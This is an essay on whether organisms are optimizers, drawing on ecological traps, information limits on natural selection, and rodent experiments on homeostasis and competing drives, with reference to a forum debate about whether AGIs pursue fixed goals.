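If selection on an animal's ancestors did all the optimizing, the animal should keep responding the same way after the response stops working. Biologists call a habitat an ecological trap if animals prefer it even though they survive or breed less well there than in other available habitats. Traps usually form when the environment changes and a cue that used to indicate a good habitat no longer does.

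Mayflies find water by the polarized light that its surface reflects. Dark asphalt reflects light in a similar way, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on dry roads, where the eggs die.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly selection may correct such a mistake. Suppose 99% of the pairs in a songbird population inherit a preference for nesting in hedges and 1% inherit a preference for open ground. A pair in a hedge used to raise three young that survived to breed, and a pair on open ground raised two. Then a new predator moves into the hedges, and pairs there raise only one. A pair needs two surviving young to replace itself, so the number of hedge-nesters halves every generation while the number of open-ground nesters stays the same.

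After ten generations, the birds on open ground outnumber the hedge-nesters by about ten to one. Selection has corrected the population's preference, but the population has shrunk to about 1% of its original size and no bird has changed its behaviour. If each bird moved to open ground after its first failed nest, the correction would take one season.

The mayfly isn't maximizing its surviving offspring when it lays eggs on a road. But it is still steering towards the shiny surface, and might well turn back towards it if a gust of wind blew it off course. Flint's definition requires an optimizing system to return to its target after a disturbance, so the mayfly could be an optimizing system with a bad target.

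It also isn't always possible to tell from a misfire whether an organism has a fixed response or made a sensible decision based on false information. A person who takes the quickest route to a shop that has closed down has optimized the journey, even though the trip was wasted. If the person finds the door locked and goes elsewhere, that suggests the behavior wasn't a fixed response. A mayfly has no chance to change course, because it dies soon after laying its eggs and never learns what happened to them. A better test would use an animal that gets repeated evidence of failure.

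People who eat too much chocolate do get such evidence, but Yudkowsky describes them as doing more than reacting. A taste bud is a sensor connected to the brain's machinery for learning from reward, so tasting chocolate makes a person want more and plan how to get it. The person may plan well. Their behaviour shows that people can optimize for things that reduce their fitness, not that people don't optimize.

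### New solutions within a lifetime

The opposite test is to see how an animal handles a problem its ancestors never faced. In twentieth-century Britain, blue tits learned to pierce the foil caps of milk bottles on doorsteps and drink the cream. Milk bottles were new to the species, so selection can't have produced a response to them beforehand.

Selection provided much of what the birds needed. Tits already pecked and tore at bark to find insects, and they had the hunger and sense of taste that let them recognize food. But living birds learned from experience that pecking at foil got them cream. A bird that tries something, finds that it works and does it again is comparing alternatives by acting rather than by planning.

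Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes the difference as a change in how evolution shaped behaviour. Evolution first produced fixed responses, such as growing towards light. Later it produced drives, such as hunger, and animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. A person inherits hunger, for example, but has to figure out that opening the fridge and eating some cheese will relieve it.

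Optimizing within a lifetime doesn't require a brain. Brette's example is the immune system, which develops antibodies against particular bacteria and other foreign objects. Different cells make different antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader well multiply. This is variation and selection inside one body, and it can produce a defence against a germ that none of the animal's ancestors encountered. Brette expects evolution to preserve general mechanisms like this one because they keep working when conditions change, and he suggests that the nervous system may be another.

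The immune system finds particular antibodies through a selection process that runs inside the animal during its life. This makes it a difficult case for the view that natural selection does the optimizing rather than the organism, even if the machinery that carries out the search evolved by natural selection.

The flatworms that regrew heads tolerant of barium chloride may be another example, since their species would not typically have met that poison. But no one knows how the worms became tolerant. If barium happened to trigger an old, general response to stress, they didn't have to search for a new one.

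These cases support a narrower conclusion than the original argument's. Tits and immune systems optimize for some things some of the time, but a mayfly laying its eggs may never optimize for anything.

### How much selection can supply

If selection did all the optimizing, it must have had enough capacity to do it. Kimura (1961) made an early estimate of that capacity in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance, so his measure has the same form as Yudkowsky's optimization power. If a gene variant starts in a thousandth of the population and eventually replaces all the others, selection has accumulated log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of genetic information.

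For one variant to replace the others, carriers of the others have to die or leave fewer offspring. Kimura found that information accumulates at a rate proportional to this reproductive loss, which he put at 0.199 per generation in natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that comes to about 1.4 × 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, in line with his own estimate of around 10⁸.

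The forum post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reaches a similarly low limit with a simpler argument. If a couple has 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of the possibilities, which is 3 bits. The post estimates roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals, divided among all the genes under selection.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that the limit can be much higher. They compare the probabilities of the various outcomes of evolution with what those probabilities would be in the same population without selection. This gives them a clearer default than anyone has for the behaviour of a tit. Their bound is

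information gained per generation ≤ *kNC*

where *N* is the size of the population and *C* is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how much fitness varies among its members. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

In their worked example, an effective population of 10,000 reproduces sexually at a cost of 0.03. The bound is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that makes 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and his co-authors think it unlikely that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

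Kimura's limit was so much stricter because he didn't account for how efficient weak selection is. When selection is so strong that only the carriers of one variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation and selection gains 1 bit per unit of cost. Much of that cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't affect the final result. Weak selection only has to make the variant slightly more likely to take over eventually, and it can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost. A large gain therefore has to come from many genes, each under weak selection.

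Simple rules fit easily within either limit. A fixed timetable for a 100-day winter, with the six behaviours and five-minute steps of Brodin's model, has 28,800 entries and takes about 74,000 bits. But a bird that followed a timetable whatever the weather would probably die.

Suppose the bird instead inherited a table that gave the right behaviour at each step for 100 possible levels of fat and 100 possible air temperatures. The table would need 288 million entries, or about 7.4 × 10⁸ bits, which is several times the information Kimura thought evolution had accumulated since the Cambrian. If the right behaviour also depended on which of ten feeding places had food, the table would be 1,024 times larger, more than a hundred times what the human genome can hold.

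A tit can't have inherited a separate answer for every situation, so selection can't have worked out each thing the bird does in advance. The bird must produce its responses from a more compact rule and what it senses at the time. That rule need not involve comparing options, because "eat until full" is also a compact rule, and it did nearly as well as the best policy in the earlier foraging example.

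### Fragile genomes

How much information selection has put into genomes is hard to measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a common method, which counts the DNA sites where a change would typically reduce fitness and assigns 2 bits to each. At least 7% of the human genome consists of such sites, so by this method it contains at least 49 megabytes of information from selection, enough for the text of about 80 books.

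Peck and Waxman show that the method can fail badly when genes interact. In their model, changing any site alters the effect of changes at every other site. A population starts with a random genome of *L* sites and accumulates beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change would help. On average this takes about ln(3*L* − 1) mutations, or about 17 for a genome of 5 million sites.

Every site now counts as under selection, because changing any of them would reduce fitness. The method therefore assigns 10 million bits to the genome, although selection has altered only about one site in 300,000 and the rest of the sequence is still random.

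Genes in real organisms don't all interact in this way, but the model also shows that a system can be fragile without being highly optimized. In the model, any single change to the genome would do harm, even though very little optimizing has taken place. Inferring optimization from premise 2 is therefore risky.

### Whether selection itself optimizes

The claim that selection optimizes and organisms don't also depends on selection being an optimizer. In the simplest case, it looks like one. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with a review of the biological theory, including a version of a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If each type of organism has a fixed fitness and there is no mutation, then in each generation

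increase in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half has a fitness of 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, in the next generation. Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remains.

With mutation, the fittest type may lose. Imagine genotypes as points on a map whose height represents fitness, with offspring landing a short random distance from their parents. Offspring born on a narrow peak often land on the low ground around it, while those born on a broad hill mostly stay on the hill. For a two-dimensional map, Harris's formula gives the long-run growth rate of a population around a peak as

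growth rate = *f* × 2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))

where *f* is the fitness at the top and *ν* is the square of the typical mutation distance divided by the square of the peak's width.

| Peak | Fitness at the top | Width compared with a typical mutation | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | The same | 1.53 |
| Broad | 2 | Ten times as wide | 1.81 |

The population on the broad peak grows tenfold relative to the other about every 14 generations, even though its best members are only half as fit. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

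One could answer that selection maximizes long-run growth instead of immediate fitness. A biologist who knew the fitnesses and the mutation rate could calculate the growth rates before the competition started, so this answer does more than relabel whatever wins. But it means that "selection maximizes fitness" is true only if fitness is defined as long-run growth.

Brette raises a more fundamental objection, that evolution has no fixed criterion. He imagines a small population of cells that live forever and don't reproduce. One of them gains the ability to divide, and its descendants soon use up the available resources. Cells of both kinds then die, but only the dividing cells can replace their losses, so they take over. If cells were scored by how long they live, evolution would have made them worse.

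Brette also argues that types can replace one another in a cycle, so "replaces" doesn't work like "is better than". Suppose bacterium B makes a toxin that kills bacterium A, so B replaces A. A mutant, C, then replaces B because it reproduces faster, but C's toxin doesn't harm A. If A also eats something that C needs, A may replace C. No score could rise at every step of this cycle, since A would have to end up with a higher score than it started with. Something similar happens in side-blotched lizards, where the most common throat colour among males changes over the years in a repeating cycle.

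In a forum discussion of this problem, one participant pointed out that a program can learn a board game by playing against itself. Few people would deny that this is optimization, even though the opponent keeps changing and the training could in principle cycle through the same strategies. The person who had raised the lizards as an objection said this example had substantially reduced their confidence in that objection.

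The game-playing program has a fixed criterion, winning, and the natural equivalent for selection is leaving descendants. But that criterion alone doesn't determine which throat colour is best for a lizard, because that depends on the colours of the other lizards.

Brette accepts that evolution has local optima. When resources are scarce, a mutation that helps organisms use them more efficiently will spread, so he expects organisms to reach an efficiency that evolution can't improve in small steps. It seems reasonable to call selection an optimizer over periods when conditions, including the other organisms, stay roughly the same. Over longer periods, it may not consistently increase anything.

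### Organisms as if maximizing fitness

Biologists often predict what an animal will do by asking what would maximize its fitness, without assuming that the animal calculates this. The biologist Alan Grafen has looked for mathematical conditions under which selection produces individuals that act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks that treating an organism as an agent makes sense when its traits serve a common purpose. Tooby and Cosmides give a reason to expect that an organism's traits usually will. Traits in the same body tend to spread or disappear together, so selection favours traits that help one another.

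*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons 1990) cites Grafen's point that fitness leaves out luck, because it is an expected number of offspring. A well-built tit may have had high fitness even if a hawk caught it on its first flight. The as-if claim is therefore about how animals would fare on average in the kinds of situation their ancestors faced.

The as-if claim can be true even if selection did all the optimizing beforehand. The toy animal that blindly repeats "eat, then warm" acts as if it were maximizing its survival, as long as nothing disturbs it.

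Several readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether his contrast was real. One said that calling organisms adaptation-executers was like calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction-executer, since Deep Blue maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions. In this reader's view, organisms likewise behave as they do because they are maximizing expected fitness, and they do so by executing adaptations.

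Others replied that Deep Blue estimates how good its position is, whereas organisms don't estimate their fitness. One critic added that the claim about expected fitness is false if it means that organisms explicitly pursue fitness, and nearly empty if it means only that selection shaped them. The second reading is compatible with anything an organism does, including acts that plainly reduce its fitness.

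A similar argument arose on the forum over a post about cybernetics. Its writer regarded optimization as a way of looking at complicated systems. On this view, an individual organism doesn't literally optimize, but pretending that it does helps to predict its behaviour. For example, if we assume that people want money, we can predict that someone will wave if offered $1,000.

A critic strongly disagreed, citing the point about adaptation-executers and saying that people who view most systems as optimizers will be misled. The critic accepted that viewing systems as optimizers is often a useful abstraction, but thought it dangerous to forget that it is an abstraction, because people may then intervene in a system based on a false idea of how it works. The writer agreed that the concern was reasonable.

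The songbirds in hedges show that the critic's worry matters only when conditions differ much from those the birds' ancestors lived in. While the hedges are safe, an observer who assumes that the birds maximize their fitness will correctly predict where they nest. After the predator arrives, the same observer will expect the birds to move, and may think that leaving them some open ground is enough. An observer who knows that the birds inherit a fixed preference for hedges will realize that somebody has to remove the predator or the hedges.

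### Built things that optimize

A more direct reply to the claim that selection did the optimizing is that something built by an optimizer may also be an optimizer. People designed both Deep Blue and the Corolla, but Deep Blue compared possible moves itself during each game, while a parked Corolla compares nothing. Knowing where a thing came from doesn't settle whether it optimizes, so we have to look at what it does.

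The same holds for organisms. In Gwern's two-level picture, both selection and the inner process it trains can optimize. The inner process may also optimize for something other than what selection favours, as the taste for chocolate shows.

The ability to learn or plan is itself an adaptation, so a tit that learns to open milk bottles is still executing an adaptation that selection produced. In this sense, so is a person searching for the best move in chess. Used this broadly, "executing adaptations" covers every behaviour and is no longer an alternative to optimizing. Contrasting the two is useful only for fixed responses, such as the mayfly's attraction to polarized light.

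Regulation falls between fixed responses and search. In one version of the toy world described earlier, a coin toss in each pair of steps decides whether energy and warmth swap. The blind animal's inherited rule is worth 11.7 bits there compared with acting at random, and sensing adds another 10 bits. Both animals inherited their rules, which for the sensing animal is "raise whichever is lower", but the sensing animal has to find out the results of the coin tosses during its own life because no ancestor could have passed them on.

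## Whether homeostasis is the goal behind animal and human behaviour

The sensing toy animal follows one rule all its life. A real animal can forage, flee, court, fight or sleep, and something has to determine which it does at any moment. One proposal is that a single fixed goal, homeostasis, determines this. This is a stronger claim than premise 4, which only requires an organism to hit a small target reliably. If the proposal were true, everything an organism did would serve one objective, and the organism would be closer to an optimizer in the strict sense.

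### A fixed goal around changing abilities

The proposal comes from a 2022 exchange in the comments on a LessWrong post called *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. The post is about future AI systems, which people often imagine as maximizers of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

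The post describes such a system as having a "wrapper", an outermost loop with a fixed final goal. Inside the wrapper are abilities such as planning, proving theorems and working out what people are thinking. The wrapper determines which of these abilities the system uses and for what, and nothing that happens inside it can change the goal. The post questions these assumptions, since humans don't seem to work that way.

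When a commenter asked for three examples of human goals that change, the author gave five. Some people who grew up eating meat stop because they come to care about animals, and in most cases the concern is new. Someone who wants above all to serve God and then loses their faith needs something else to live for. Mathematicians devote their lives to a subject they had once not heard of. Some people have children because they expect parenthood to change what they value, and want it to. The author's youthful wish to find the one true ethics has also faded. People can plan rationally towards a goal, but the author regards this as one more ability, which the outermost loop sometimes uses.

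The commenter tailcalled replied that these examples were mostly about values, which do behave strangely. Homeostasis seemed to tailcalled a more central example of a human goal and a much better fit for the expected-utility picture. Tailcalled counted getting enough food and particular nutrients, finding shelter and avoiding injury as part of homeostasis. Tailcalled then copied the post's description of the wrapper, replacing the AI's final goal with homeostasis. On this account, people may farm, forage or work for pay, but they always need to eat.

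Tailcalled gave two reasons for thinking that people need such a wrapper. Without one, they would have no principle for deciding which subgoal to pursue at a given moment, or how much of one to give up for another. They would also run into "salt-starvation problems", a reference to an experiment that Steve, a forum writer, discusses in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. The experiment seems to show that animals can try to meet a need they have never felt before.

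### Wanting salt for the first time

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, straight into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats got the solutions whatever they did, so the levers were only signals.

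The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, at first without any solution.

As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. When they got the salt solution again later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good. After several days, when their sodium levels had recovered, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

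When the lever first attracted them, the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting, so experience can't have taught them that they would like it. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula that combines what the animal has learned with the state of its body. For a signal that comes just before a taste, a simplified version is

appeal = *r* + ln *κ*

where *r* is the learned value of the signal and *κ* depends on the animal's present state. Normally *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the rat goes by what it has learned. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −3 and salt deficiency raises *κ* to 150. The lever's appeal then goes from −3 to about +2 without any new learning.

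But *κ* can't be the same for every signal. If it were, the third lever, with a learned value of about zero, would have become even more attractive than the salt lever. The change must be specific to signs of salt. This weakens the experiment as evidence for a wrapper, because a separate drive for salt would explain the result just as well as a general goal of staying healthy. The rats also weren't carrying out a sensible plan to get salt, since gnawing the lever had never produced any.

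### What thirsty rats have to learn

Steve later replaced the first essay with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which compares the salt result with one from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty, pressed the lever much more.

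This is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal that all of an animal's abilities serve. The inexperienced rats were thirsty and had learned which action produced a drink. A wrapper directed at homeostasis should have used that knowledge to relieve their thirst.

The essay suggests that salt was different because the rats expected it very soon. In its account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make some expected sensations attractive or unattractive, depending on the state of the body. These circuits depend on predictions from the rest of the brain that are strong only when the sensation is very close. The salt solution arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared. But to get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap, so the innate circuits had little to respond to when the rat was deciding whether to press.

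Another of Balleine's results supports this. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but didn't then open the flap. In the essay's picture, they set off for the food and lose interest when they get close. A later experiment confirmed that experience of the new bodily state mattered less for actions with almost immediate results. The rest of the account is a hypothesis, offered without proof. But if a wrapper were in charge, the rat's needs should determine whether it starts on a plan, whereas in these rats a change in need affected only the last step.

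### Hunger strikes, college and the gym

One participant pointed out that people sometimes starve themselves to death or choose martyrdom, for reasons they find very compelling. This suggested that keeping the body going ranks alongside a person's other reasons rather than above them. Tailcalled conceded that it was too strong to say there was "no way" to change the goal, but maintained that homeostasis is much harder to disrupt than most other pursuits.

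That concession abandons the claim that homeostasis is a wrapper. A wrapper determines which pursuit wins, whereas a robust drive is one of the competing pursuits, even if it usually wins. A hunger striker still has the drive to eat, but it has lost to another pursuit.

The weaker claim about robustness is well supported. A hungry animal tends to shut down growth, reproduction and the sensing of pain, while exploring more for food, according to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*. Virgin female mice usually ignore pups or care for them, but *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* reports that a few hours without food made the mice more likely to attack pups.

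Another objection was that homeostasis doesn't explain why people go on dates, to college or to the gym. Tailcalled replied that it was only meant to explain a large class of behaviours that are hard to talk people out of and that they need in order to do anything else effectively.

A defender could still say that homeostasis controls behaviour when it is under threat and leaves people free the rest of the time. Another answer under *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* similarly describes humans as having "a few stark preferences" that stop being urgent after a little effort. This reasonably describes someone who eats lunch and goes back to work. But it doesn't explain what the person works on, or most of what people do when they have enough food and shelter.

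One commenter speculated that much of Martin Heidegger's philosophy amounts to the idea that people are "homeostats for roles". On this view, people do everything in order to be something, such as a good father, a professor or an artist. That would explain why people go to college or the gym, but people change roles as they change values, so the goal would no longer be fixed.

### Proxies for health

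Tailcalled also acknowledged that the body regulates itself through proxies, so strictly speaking a person optimizes the proxies. One example is hunger, which in mice depends heavily on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that respond to hormones in the blood. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* reports that well-fed mice ate as if starved when researchers stimulated these neurons, and that adult mice stopped eating and died when researchers destroyed the neurons with a toxin.

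Tailcalled suggested that the proxies could be part of how the brain estimates expected utility. If so, the overfed mouse is doing the right thing for a starving animal, and its only mistake is believing that it is starving. Someone who takes the quickest route to a shop, not knowing it has closed down, makes the same kind of mistake.

The mice that stopped eating are harder to explain in this way. A mouse without AgRP neurons still has an empty stomach and a weakening body. If its underlying goal were to stay healthy, we might expect it to eat anyway, as ill people sometimes do when they have no appetite. The goal may have depended on information from these neurons and failed without it. But if the goal has no effect on eating without hunger, it is difficult to distinguish from hunger itself.

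### Whose survival?

Another comment pointed out that survival is awkward to maximize because it isn't always clear who has to survive. People might change themselves so much that their proxies for survival changed too. They might overlap with other beings, or there might be several copies of them. A utility function has to assign a number to each of these outcomes, and "keep me alive" doesn't determine what those numbers should be.

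Some organisms raise a version of this problem. When an amoeba divides, neither half is more clearly the original, so there may be no answer to whether the original survived. Its chemistry keeps working anyway, because a mechanism that corrects a cell's acidity responds to the acidity around it and does not need to identify a self. The problem therefore affects the attempt to rewrite homeostasis as expected utility, but not ordinary homeostasis.

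### Breeding to death

Animals often give up their own survival to reproduce, which is a more serious problem for the fixed-goal claim. The brown antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, is an extreme case. Males breed once, at about eleven months old, in a season of around two weeks. A single mating can take many hours. The males' stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems fail, and they all die by the end of the season or soon after. Some females live to breed again the following year.

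Selection could favour breeding at the expense of survival. Suppose a male puts all his effort into breeding, fathers ten young and dies. A more careful male fathers six and has a one in five chance of surviving to father six more the next year. The careful male averages 7.2 young, so males like him will become rarer even though they are better at staying alive.

tailcalled defined homeostasis as keeping conditions where the animal is healthily alive. Even if the antechinus's targets shift in the breeding season, as they do in allostasis, the shift doesn't keep those conditions, because it kills every male.

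Tailcalled's own account allows for such cases, since it treats homeostasis as a proxy for what evolution favours, which is reproducing and helping relatives. That explains why most animals keep themselves alive most of the time. It also implies that selection will favour reproducing and helping relatives over homeostasis wherever they conflict, so homeostasis can't determine everything else.

The conflict also appears in animals that don't die of it. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, gave male mice 20 minutes with food, a receptive female, or both. They tested each male when it had eaten freely and when it had fasted for 18 or 48 hours. The males ate less with a female present than they did alone, even after the 48-hour fast. After that fast, they also spent less time mating if food was available, but if there was no food, they mated for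 about as long as when they were well fed.

Each drive weakened the other, by an amount that depended on what was in the cage. The males' behaviour is compatible with putting survival first and eating later, since a twenty-minute delay won't starve a mouse and they ate more once the female had gone, but the results don't require such a ranking.

### Many drives in competition

These results fit the view that an animal has many goals and no single one governs its behaviour. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothalamus as a set of separate circuits, each directed at one need, such as feeding, drinking or mating. Other circuits, linking the cortex to a deeper region called the striatum, learn more flexible goals that serve these needs. When goals conflict, the striatum acts as a "parliament" that determines which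 one the animal pursues.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues regard each goal as a rough proxy for fitness. In their view, the goals together track fitness better than any single goal pursued to excess, and addiction is a case in which the system gets stuck on one goal. Their article is a short commentary that interprets other people's experiments and does not test the idea.

Tailcalled's point about arbitration still needs an answer, because a hungry and thirsty animal has to do one thing at a time. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) placed hungry, thirsty mice in front of two equally accessible spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the mouse got the reward from whichever spout it licked first. The mice made hundreds of these choices until they were full.

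The mice chose the same reward, food or water, many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. A mouse that ranked its needs would instead have eaten until it was full and then drunk, or the reverse, and one that always attended to the greater need would have evened the two out and then alternated regularly.

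The switches were partly random. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons in hungry mice for ten seconds at a time, the mice became more likely to switch to water, but they didn't always switch. Richman and colleagues model the mouse's state as drifting randomly over a landscape of hills and valleys, whose shape changes with the mouse's needs. The state tends to stay in one valley until random drift moves it into another.

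Persistence and noise are enough to decide between an animal's needs, so it doesn't need a further goal to do this. They also work well. The earlier animal that always turned to its greater need spent most of its time walking between food and water, and it would save most of that walking by staying with one activity for long stretches.

The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of homeostatic goal. The mice could keep going until they had enough of both rewards, so the order may not have mattered much to their health, and a maximizer can choose at random between options of equal value. But the experiment does count against the rule for combining needs that Keramati and Gutkin used to show that reward-seeking can amount to homeostasis. Under their formula, relieving the greater need usually brings more reward, so the mice should have switched between the rewards much more often.

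An answer under *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* gives a reason to expect competing goals to merge. In its example, a woman named Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort, so both would do better to agree on one compromise and pursue it. Selection can have a similar effect on an animal's drives, because animals whose drives constantly counteract each other leave fewer young. The resulting compromise would tend to leave many descendants. For a blue tit that usually means staying alive until spring, and for a male antechinus it means two weeks of mating.
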